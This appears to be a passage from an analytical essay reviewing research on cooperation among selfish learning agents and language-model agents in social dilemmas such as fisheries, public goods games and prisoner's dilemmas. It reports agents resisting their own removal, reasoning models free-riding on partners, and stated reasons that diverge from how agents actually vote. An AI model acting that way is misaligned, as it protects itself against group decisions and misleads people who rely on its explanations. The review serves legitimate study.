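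*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post about this work by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), compares the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics. But the paper itself describes the agents as boundedly rational and says that the model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, not by deliberation.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) put twelve agents in an orchard that worked like the one in Commons Harvest. An empty spot had a 10% chance of growing a new apple at each step if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1% chance if one or two remained, and no chance if none did. The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps.

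A single agent in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together moved at random for about 900 episodes, eating whatever apples they came across, and the orchard stayed healthy. Then they became so good at finding apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

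The agents had learned to shoot each other, not to be more considerate, and this left fewer of them eating at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. The beam therefore kept the apples from running out, but it did not produce cooperation in any ordinary sense. Shooting was itself a social dilemma. Late in training, an agent always did better by using the beam, however many others used it, but the group collected the most when seven agents did not use it.

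When only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam, it defended a small territory, harvested it carefully and ate more than the others, who depleted the rest. On maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Without the walls, it lost this advantage. In all these experiments, each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself. The result was peace, depletion or private property, depending on how abundant the apples were, whether the map had walls and which agents could fire the beam.

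### Changing the reward

One remedy is to train agents on more than their own payoff. The simplest version gives every agent the group's total, but Hughes and colleagues report that this works poorly because of the "lazy agent" problem. If an agent receives the same reward whether it works or a teammate does, it has trouble learning that its own work matters. (The problem is not insuperable, since Willis and colleagues later sustained cooperation among seven agents by sharing rewards gradually.)

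Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents the dislike of inequality that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. They could not use the formula directly, because agents in a video game rarely eat at the same moment, and whoever had just eaten would seem to be ahead. Each agent therefore compares running totals of recent rewards, which fade with time. Even a small dislike of being ahead then has a large effect, because the agent is penalized at every step while the totals fade. Suppose the totals fade by 5% a step and the weight on being ahead is 0.05. An agent that eats one more apple than everybody else loses 0.05 points now and slightly less at each later step. These losses add up to 1 point, the whole value of the apple.

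The researchers tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, versions of the river-cleaning and orchard games described earlier in which agents could also fine one another. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed in both games. A dislike of being ahead, which the researchers compare to guilt, helped most in Cleanup, but only if enough agents had it. Envy, a dislike of being behind, did not help there. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and one envious agent per group was enough because it fined those who ate too fast.

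Guilt and envy both give agents early feedback about overeating. An agent that eats too many apples may not see the damage for hundreds of steps, and by then it is hard to learn what caused it. Guilt, or a fine from an envious neighbour, comes almost immediately. The Harvest result also shows that a preference need not be kind to sustain cooperation, since envious agents protected the orchard from agents that wanted only apples.

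Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked what happens if someone can change only one agent. They trained that agent on a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's, using the same s and 1 − s formula as above. In their stag hunt, two hunters get 2 each, anyone who forages gets 1, and a lone hunter gets a lower payoff, which they varied.

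Suppose the lone hunter gets −3. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 80% likely to hunt. A prosocial agent, which gives equal weight to both rewards, also counts the −3 its partner would get from hunting alone, so its threshold is only 40%. If it starts hunting, a selfish partner soon learns that hunting earns it more and joins in. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, and it raised that agent's own long-run payoff. A person who cared only about their own income could therefore have a reason to build a prosocial agent.

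This works because both agents already prefer to hunt once the other does. But in our prisoner's dilemma, an agent with equal weights always cooperates, and a selfish partner learns to exploit it. Cooperation is harder to reach in larger groups, even in stag hunts. With five agents, one prosocial agent could make a large difference if it was at the centre of a star-shaped network. When every agent played with every other, or when the success of a joint project depended on its least hard-working member, sometimes even several prosocial agents were not enough.

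### Learning how others learn

The other remedy leaves the reward selfish but drops the assumption that other agents are like the weather. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how the two agents play, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁, taking θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent tries to raise the reward it will get *after* its partner's next learning step, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains. In the form given by *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), it changes θ₁ in the direction

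$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big]^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2,$$

where η is the size of the partner's learning step. The first term is ordinary selfish learning. The second combines how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's play with how far its own play can bring that change about.

In the earlier example, Row and Column both cooperate half the time. If Row cooperates more often after Column has cooperated, Row immediately loses points, which is why an independent learner cooperates less often instead. But the change also makes cooperation more rewarding for Column, so Column's next step will be more cooperative, which benefits Row. This benefit outweighs the immediate loss if η is above about 0.07. If Row cooperates more often after Column has *defected*, Row loses points and also rewards defection. Row therefore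 learns to return cooperation and punish defection, much like tit for tat.

In the experiments, independent learners ended up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while most pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat. LOLA also earned more than the other learning algorithms tested against the same opponents. LOLA agents are narrowly self-interested in the full, far-sighted sense, because they take into account how others will respond.

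However, LOLA is logically flawed when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because they expect to shape others without having to adapt in return. This mistake may explain why LOLA can push agents away from outcomes where both should stay. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods like LOLA, which calculate the partner's update, from methods that learn by watching how the partner changes over many updates. The second kind needs no formula for how the partner learns, but Weis and colleagues point out that it requires one agent to learn much more slowly than the other.

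A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, is easier to use with several agents and complicated games. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. With one constant w in place of two, agent i learns as if the advantage of its action at time t were

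$$A^i_t + w \sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\delta^{\,t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t.$$

The inner sum measures how well things have gone recently for agent i. Suppose an action takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, and w is 0.5. If the inner sum is +2, the action counts as −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = +2, so the agent learns to be generous. If the sum is −2, the action counts as −4. The agent weights its partner's gains positively when things have gone well and negatively when they have gone badly, although its goal is still its own reward.

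Weis and colleagues found that agents could learn to cooperate without any of these mechanisms. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player scored 1 point per round for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Half of each agent's games were against another learner. The rest were against simple programs whose probabilities of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round were chosen at random. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from play.

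The researchers used two learning methods. The first, a standard one, adjusts a network to favor actions that lead to better results. In the second, a network learns to predict the actions and rewards in a game, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and becomes more likely to choose actions with better predicted results. The agents then play new games and retrain the network on the results. Under both methods, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

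Two variations led to mutual defection. In the first, the agents never met the simple programs. In the second, they met them but knew from the start who their opponent was. To find out why uncertainty mattered, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three stages:

1. An agent that plays many different programs learns to adapt during a game, finding the best reply to whatever opponent it meets.
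2. A new agent that trains against this adaptable agent learns to extort it, using its willingness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two extortioners train against each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and both learn to cooperate.

The result resembles the argument of Kreps and his colleagues that a small doubt about the other player makes cooperation rational for most of a long game. The mechanism differs, but in both cases selfish players do better as a pair when neither is sure what kind of player the other is. Many of the students in Hilbe's study resisted extortion even though doing so lowered their own payoffs, but in this experiment extortion is also a step toward cooperation.

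The evidence is limited to two small networks in one simple game. With the standard method, two extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell into mutual defection. We also don't yet know whether larger networks would learn to defect near the hundredth round and then reason backwards from there.

### The Selfish Algorithm

Mahmoodi, West and Gonzalez (2020), in *Selfish Algorithm and Emergence of Collective Intelligence*, make a stronger claim. They say that cooperation can emerge from agents that simply follow changes in their own payoffs, with no social network or norm of reciprocity built in. After each game, an agent compares its payoff now, Π(t), with its payoff from its previous game, even if that was with somebody else:

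$$\Delta = \chi\,\frac{\Pi(t)-\Pi(t-1)}{|\Pi(t)|+|\Pi(t-1)|}.$$

The agent becomes more likely to repeat its last choice with the same partner if Δ is positive, and less likely if Δ is negative. The parameter χ sets how strongly it reacts to Δ. Two optional mechanisms also use Δ. In one, the agent learns which partners to play with, and in the other, which the researchers call trust, it learns whether to replace its own decision with its partner's.

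The table shows results from a later version of the paper by Mahmoodi and colleagues. Twenty agents started as defectors. Each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation, up to 1.9 for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 for mutual defection or being exploited. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced half the agents with permanent defectors, or raised the payoff for mutual defection to as much as 0.2.

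| What agents can do | Mutual cooperation when exploiting pays 1.9 | Among the remaining agents, with half replaced by defectors | As mutual defection pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn only | 45% | About 25% | Falls steadily |
| Learn and choose partners | 62% | About 85% | Falls even more |
| Learn and copy partners | About 90% | High level not sustained | Holds up |
| All three | Highest of the four | About 95% | Holds up |

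Much of the cooperation from learning alone comes from the two zero payoffs. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a player does worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting against one, but here it gets 0 either way. Because no payoff is below 0, mutual defection also can't improve on an agent's previous payoff, so it never makes the agent more likely to defect. If mutual defection instead gives 0.2 and the agent got 0 in its previous game, Δ has its largest possible value and strongly reinforces defection. This fits the fall in cooperation in the last column.

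Choosing partners protects cooperators from permanent defectors, whom they can learn to avoid. Partner choice also raises cooperation when mutual defection brings no reward. But as the reward for mutual defection rises, cooperation falls further with partner choice than without it. Mahmoodi and colleagues explain that an agent can then settle into defecting with a favourite partner and stop exploring.

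Cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma therefore depends mostly on copying. If one agent copies the other, they both cooperate or both defect, so neither can exploit the other and cooperation always earns a higher reward. Hintze and Adami's copying agents had a similar effect. Copying is a demanding assumption, since the copier has to know its partner's decision before it moves, and the partner must not be able to change that decision. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma neither player has this information, and a selfish player who did would use it to defect.

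The agents are narrowly self-interested, and the model shows that they can cooperate without knowing anyone else's payoffs. They do use information about others' behaviour, since they remember each partner separately, and those that copy need to see what the partner has decided. The model therefore doesn't show that they can cooperate without such information, although the researchers sometimes suggest that it does.

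### Other-regarding, or only differently paid?

An agent trained on a shared reward helps others, but it may not care about them. Arguably, it still wants only its own reward, and somebody has changed what it gets rewarded for.

Hughes and colleagues distinguish the reward an agent gets from the game, such as an apple, from the subjective reward it learns from, which may also include guilt or envy. If the apples are the payoff, a guilty agent has other-regarding preferences, because its utility depends on how many apples others have. Treating the subjective reward as the payoff would make every reinforcement learner narrowly self-interested by definition, which repeats the psychological egoist's mistake of counting whatever motivates an agent as a benefit to it.

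It is harder to distinguish concern for others from a contract to share. Suppose two agents must give each other half their apples, while two others keep their apples but learn from the average of both agents' rewards. The learning program receives the same numbers in both cases, so the same training would produce the same networks, and the pairs would differ only in who ends up with the apples. If either kind of sharing ended while training continued, the agents would learn to be selfish. If it ended after training had stopped, they would go on helping each other.

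We can distinguish a prosocial agent from one that cooperates to influence its partner by pairing each with a partner that never responds to what it does. In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner always cooperates. An agent that gives equal weight to both payoffs prefers to cooperate, with a utility of 3 against 2.5 for defecting. A far-sighted selfish agent defects and takes the 5 points, because cooperating would not change the partner's behaviour. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained behaved like the selfish agent. They learned to cooperate with each other, but mostly defected when they recognised an opponent as a fixed program that, unlike tit for tat, did not reciprocate.

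## Do societies of language-model agents sustain cooperation?

The learning agents in the last section had a stake in their games because each reward changed the network of the agent that earned it. A language model is a program trained first on a vast number of documents to predict text, and then to give answers that people approve of or that solve problems. When researchers describe a prisoner's dilemma to it and ask for a move, it has no stake in the game, because the points are only words in the prompt. The model cannot use them for anything, and in the experiments below they do not change its network.

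It is therefore unclear what would make a language model selfish. If a model keeps everything it has in a public goods game, it may have been disposed to do so by its training, instructed to score as high as it can, or prompted to play a character who cares about nobody else. A model that maximises its score on instruction is like a hired player who tries to win because that is the job. We can call it narrowly self-interested, with the score as its payoff, but its motive came from whoever wrote the prompt, and a different prompt can remove it.

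In the fishing simulations, "collapse" means that agents exhaust a shared resource, and in the public goods games it means that cooperation breaks down. Where agents can die, it means that the population, or one type of agent, dies out. The small calculations are ours unless we credit a source.

### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds sharing a pasture or factory owners polluting a river.

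The instructions explained the rules without encouraging greed or restraint, so the main comparison varied the model and therefore its training. Each model had 15 runs of up to 12 months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource to the end in 8 runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4 Turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. Eight other models, mostly smaller, never sustained the resource to the end and usually exhausted it in the first month.

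Greed explains such early failures poorly. If the five agents keep the lake full, they can share 50 tons a month, and each ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty it in the first month, each gets 20. Even an agent that takes 60 tons at once while the others take 10 each ends the year with half what it would have caught if all five had held back. Far-sighted selfish agents would have good reason not to empty the lake, at least early in the year.

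Many of the models seem to have failed at the arithmetic instead. Piatti and colleagues also gave each model separate test questions. When choosing a catch without any discussion, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. A model's accuracy on these questions strongly predicted how long its societies lasted. Discussion helped the better models, which overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk.

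The researchers then tested moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?", which is close to the one Alger and Weibull's moral agents ask themselves. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, to the effect that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Societies lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. But the added sentence also included the exact sustainable amount, which many of the agents could not work out. To separate the effect of the moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the amount, researchers would have to give some agents the number without mentioning what everyone does.

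Only one experiment in the study included an agent instructed to be selfish. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm, and then a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In one successful run, the newcomer caught a lot at first, then cut its catch after the others talked to it. The drop in survival is a difference of only three runs out of 15, so it is weak evidence of how much harm one selfish agent does.

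### Newer models on a harsher lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, on a variant of the fishery. In this version, each agent needed seven tons a round and dropped out permanently if its savings could not cover a shortfall. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

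On a lake of the original size, without laws, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5% of 40 runs. In 52.5% of runs, the society reached the end without anyone starving. The first measure is more comparable to GovSim's survival rate. The average of 72.5% across eight models, some of them small, is higher than the 53.3% for the best model of 2024 in GovSim, but the two games differ too much for us to measure the improvement.

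The share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws, but Rehm reports that the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake gradually shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, laws hardly helped, and only one society in 40 reached the end without starvation. The agents often proposed laws that would remove some members, but nearly always voted those laws down.

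Rehm used this situation to test how easily a prompt can change an agent's concern for itself. Each agent voted on a fixed law that would remove a named member, sometimes the voter itself. On the shrinking lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. The sentence about duty barely changed their willingness to remove another member.

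The models, the lake and the law were the same in all three cases. A selfishness factor inferred from these votes would differ for each sentence, so it would describe a model together with its prompt, not fixed preferences. The models did have some tendency of their own, because in seven of the eight, agents who had written a removal rule were more likely to vote for it when it turned out to remove a peer rather than themselves.

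### Reasoning and free-riding

When Rehm let the agents reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, 11 of 40 societies on the shrinking lake avoided starvation, up from 1 of 40. Two studies from 2025 had reported that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. Both compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering.

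In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2. Each player had 100 points and could contribute either all of them or none. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round games. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. They then compared four pairs of models, each pair from one developer, in this game and in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

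| Model | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Contributed in the public goods game (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

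Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. The developer mattered at least as much as the reasoning did. Claude hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3 nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without special reasoning.

Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o alone earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of o1 alone. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. But o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o, so it did not defect unconditionally.

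In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Four ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest setting).

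The title of the paper overstates the case against reasoning. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, so more reasoning went with more generosity. That trend is shaky too, because the researchers could afford only one run at the high setting. They could also afford only one run of o1-preview. The other averages come from five runs each.

### What reasoning models may be doing

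Neither study gave the models a goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left goals out of their prompts, and Li and Shirado told the models that preferable strategies were uncertain. The models therefore had to infer what was expected of them. A model that treated the prompt as a game theory exercise would choose the dominant strategy, which was to keep everything. That choice would be little evidence of how the model behaves in other settings, just as a student's expected answer of "defect" in an economics exam is little evidence of how the student treats flatmates.

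*CoopEval* (2026), a test of language models in social dilemmas, gives this explanation some support. It reports that modern models given selfish instructions defected throughout the unmodified games, regardless of their size or whether they were reasoning models. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared when the goal was fixed, so reasoning may affect which goal a model assumes when it isn't given one.

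Alternatively, the models may look only one move ahead. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models in repeated games often calculated the expected score for a single round and defected on that basis, even when this lost them points later. When the prompt emphasised the long run, a reasoning model's cooperation with generous partners stayed high and steady. The defection looks more like short-sightedness than settled indifference to others, and a far-sighted selfish agent would avoid it.

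Li and Shirado suggest, more speculatively, that human feedback during training rewards helpful answers, which makes quick replies generous, while developers first devised reasoning techniques for contests such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They also assume that the two models in each pair had broadly the same training apart from the reasoning. If that is wrong, some of the difference between the models comes from other differences in training.

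The same problem affects the most recent comparison. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. Each model received its partner's reputation before the game and a picture of the partner's face after each round. The researchers point out that the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training.

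The older models cooperated 74% of the time with generous partners and much less with extortioners, as Hilbe's students did. A smiling or angry face also influenced them. The newer models relied more on the partner's actions and reputation.

de Melo and colleagues added a useful control called the harmony game, in which cooperating is the best move for each player whatever the other does. A narrowly self-interested agent should always cooperate in it. The newer models almost always did, while the older ones were less reliable. So when an older model defected in a prisoner's dilemma, it may simply have misunderstood the payoffs.

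In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating, while others systematically defected. This is the difference we found between a constrained maximiser and a merely far-sighted agent. An opponent that knows which model it faces could exploit either habit, for example by defecting one round earlier against a model that always defects in the last.

Less calculating models can have the opposite fault of cooperating too readily. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared open-source models with people who played either with a fixed partner or with changing ones. Unlike people, most of the models did not adjust their behaviour to the arrangement, and several cooperated more than people did in both. Far-sighted self-interest cannot explain cooperation that does not depend on whether the partner will return.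 These models seem to have cooperated out of habit, which a selfish partner could exploit.

### Playing with copies

All five agents in a GovSim lake are the same model, as are all seven in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. This may make cooperation easier than it would be among different models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, in four games, one of them a public goods game. Pairs cooperated more when the two models were more alike.

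Models also respond to being told that they are alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar they were to their partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Six of them always defected when the score was 0%, always cooperated when it was 100%, and cooperated more as it rose in between.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models care about their own kind. Suppose an agent wants only its own points and believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability p. In our prisoner's dilemma, it expects 3p points if it cooperates and 5 − 4p if it defects, so it prefers to cooperate when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many game theorists would reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's. But a narrowly self-interested model that reasoned this way would cooperate with a near copy of itself and defect against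 a stranger.

Models that reasoned more followed the formal theory more closely, which fits this explanation. But three models cooperated even when the prompt mentioned a similarity score without revealing it, and some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of things in common. Those models were responding at least partly to the wording.

### Four moral types in competition

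So far the agents have differed in training or instructions. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, varied the assigned character. All their agents run on one model, GPT-5-mini, and all want to survive and reproduce, but the prompt gives each of them one of four moral types:

- Universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them.
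- Reciprocal agents help those who show the same concern in return.
- Kin-focused agents help their relatives and treat everyone else as a means.
- Selfish agents care for nobody. They have offspring but do nothing for them afterwards.

The agents live as hunter-gatherers. They lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants, which is safe, or by hunting, which brings more food but is dangerous to do alone. They can also talk, share food, rob and fight. Children inherit their parents' type without mutation. Each run starts with two agents of each type, and a type survives if it has any living members at step 80.

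| Conditions | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, two rounds of talk per step, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk per step | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Across all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. That overstates their results, since selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones when food was plentiful and outlasted kin-focused ones in two of the harder settings. Each of those settings had only four runs, so one different result would change the order.

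When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents took advantage of the universal agents' help and spent the surplus on their families, which eventually became large enough to support themselves. When food was scarce, selfish agents recognised one another as rivals and fought, while reciprocal agents hunted together and kept free-riders out. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish agent, whereas universal agents never had to judge anyone and gave others no reason to suspect them.

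Selfish agents also have a handicap that has little to do with cooperation between adults: by definition, they don't feed their young. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent. Zhou and colleagues defined selfishness this way because a selfish agent that fed its young would be hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one. But a biologist who measures self-interest by number of offspring would call feeding them the selfish strategy. Running the simulation with newborns that can feed themselves could show how much of the selfish agents' failure is due to neglected children.

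The researchers acknowledge that each agent's behaviour follows from its instructions. Before acting, an agent checks that its plan fits its moral type. But the prompts do not determine which type will survive. When the researchers repeated the first setting with two other models, kin-focused agents again did best, in 7 of 8 runs with Qwen-3.5 and 5 of 8 with Kimi-K2.5. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of GPT-5-mini, at least where food is plentiful.

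These runs do not test whether a large cooperative population could resist a few selfish newcomers, because all the types start in equal numbers. There is little other evidence on selection over generations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who found that language-model agents developed various social norms through repeated interaction and selection over generations. *CoopEval* reports that letting successful models become more common raised cooperation when the game included mechanisms that reward it, unlike in the unmodified games.

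### Language models in Sugarscape

Assigning agents a disposition does not always have much effect. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues put 50 GPT-4o-mini agents into a version of Sugarscape that has only sugar. Each agent has a number between −1 and 1, a sort of family marker that its offspring inherit with small changes. According to the prompt, two agents will be more aggressive to each other the more their numbers differ. An agent may attack a neighbour, and whichever of the two has more sugar nearly always wins, killing the other and taking everything it has.

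The difference in markers explained less than 0.1% of the variation in decisions to attack. Agents responded more to their circumstances, attacking more often when they had more sugar than their target, although they could not see how much the target had. Moroni and colleagues call this an emergent combat rationality. A simpler explanation may be that agents know their own reserves and attack more often when those reserves are large. They would then usually have more sugar than their target without having assessed the target.

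Scarcity also mattered in an earlier study that Moroni and colleagues summarise. When food was extremely scarce, agents running on the strongest models attacked in over 80% of cases, though nobody had told them to be aggressive. In the new simulations, populations shrank gradually from their initial 50, and fastest where sugar was scarcest. We can't tell from either result how much selfishness a society can survive, because the researchers, unlike Kremer-Herman and Gupta, did not vary how much weight an agent gave to others.

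Most of the groups in this section had between two and eight members, and even 50 agents is a small society. Larger groups find it harder to sustain cooperation by threats, so cooperation among five agents sharing a lake is poor evidence that thousands of agents on an open network would cooperate.

### Familiar games and stated reasons

A language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the model may repeat a textbook lesson instead of working out a move. Li and Shirado tried to reduce this problem by not telling the models in advance that their ten-round game would be repeated. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* replaced the usual labels with "blue" and "yellow", and the models still cooperated more than people. Changing the labels is a weak test, however, because the payoffs are as recognisable as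 the names. The harmony game is a better test, since a model that has merely memorised "defect" or "cooperate" for this sort of table will get either that game or the prisoner's dilemma wrong.

The amount of game history in the prompt can also change the result. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated in almost every round with either amount of history. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reported either that a longer history sharply reduces cooperation or that it makes no difference.

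Researchers often use the models' own explanations to study why they cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these explanations into categories. Agents in groups that became more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than agents in groups that drifted into defection. The latter more often mentioned equilibria and free-riding. This correlation doesn't show that the reasons agents gave caused their choices.

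Agents sometimes use the language of self-interest when they have nothing to gain. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied a task in which agents could share information at no cost to themselves. OpenAI's o3 still bargained over it, using words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. Bargaining was a mistake even by selfish standards, because unconditional sharing worked better than any trade. GPT-4.1-mini rarely used such language but also did badly, because it was not competent enough at the task. The paper warns that a model's stated reasoning may justify a choice after the fact rather than determine it.

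Rehm's votes show that an agent's stated ethical concern may predict little about how it votes. Agents reported an ethical concern about removing a member on more than 90% of ballots, whichever sentence the prompt contained and however they voted. In another test, they approved a removal 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent and the removal was immediate, and 55% of the time when the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen later. Most agents that voted on the delayed version described the removal in their own words, so they had not overlooked it. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that mentioned the removal still voted for the delayed version. GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it in 95% of its explanations and never voted in favour in those cases.

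## Can rules and incentives replace concern for others?

In Rehm's experiment, one sentence in a prompt changed how much an agent cared about others. If concern for others is that easy to change, it is an unreliable basis for a society. The alternative is to rely on rules, on the view that narrowly self-interested agents will cooperate without caring about each other if the rules attach the right rewards and penalties to each choice.

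We assume below that agents are narrowly self-interested unless we say otherwise. "Collapse" means a breakdown of cooperation, except in Sugarscape, where it means the population dies out. The small calculations are ours unless we credit a source.

### A fine in the public goods game

In the public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, a player gains 0.8 by withholding its unit. Suppose an official fines anyone who does this 1 unit. If the other nine contribute, a free-rider ends with 1.8 units and a contributor with 2. If nobody else contributes, a free-rider ends with nothing and a contributor with 0.2. Contributing is now the dominant strategy, as it is with any fine above 0.8 per unit withheld. The fine doesn't change what the players want or require them to trust each other.

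A fine that deters everyone is cheap because nobody ends up paying it. A reward of 1 unit for each contribution would give the players the same incentive, but someone would have to provide ten units every round.

The official also has to notice who withheld. The fine must be above 1.6 units if the official catches half of all free-riders, and above 8 units if it catches one in ten. But a free-rider never has more than 2.8 units to lose. If the official can take at most everything a player has, full contribution is an equilibrium in a single round only when it catches at least 29% of free-riders.

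### Deals and contracts

Fines are one way to change what a selfish agent will do. Another is to let agents make promises they cannot break. In the system that Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed for agents with conflicting goals, each agent announces at the same time the move it will make if there is no agreement and a list of outcomes it would accept. If an outcome is on every list, it becomes the deal, and the agents must carry it out. If several outcomes are on every list, a fair arbiter picks one.

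In our prisoner's dilemma, the lists look like this:

| Outcome | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | On Row's list | On Column's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 | 5 | No | Yes |

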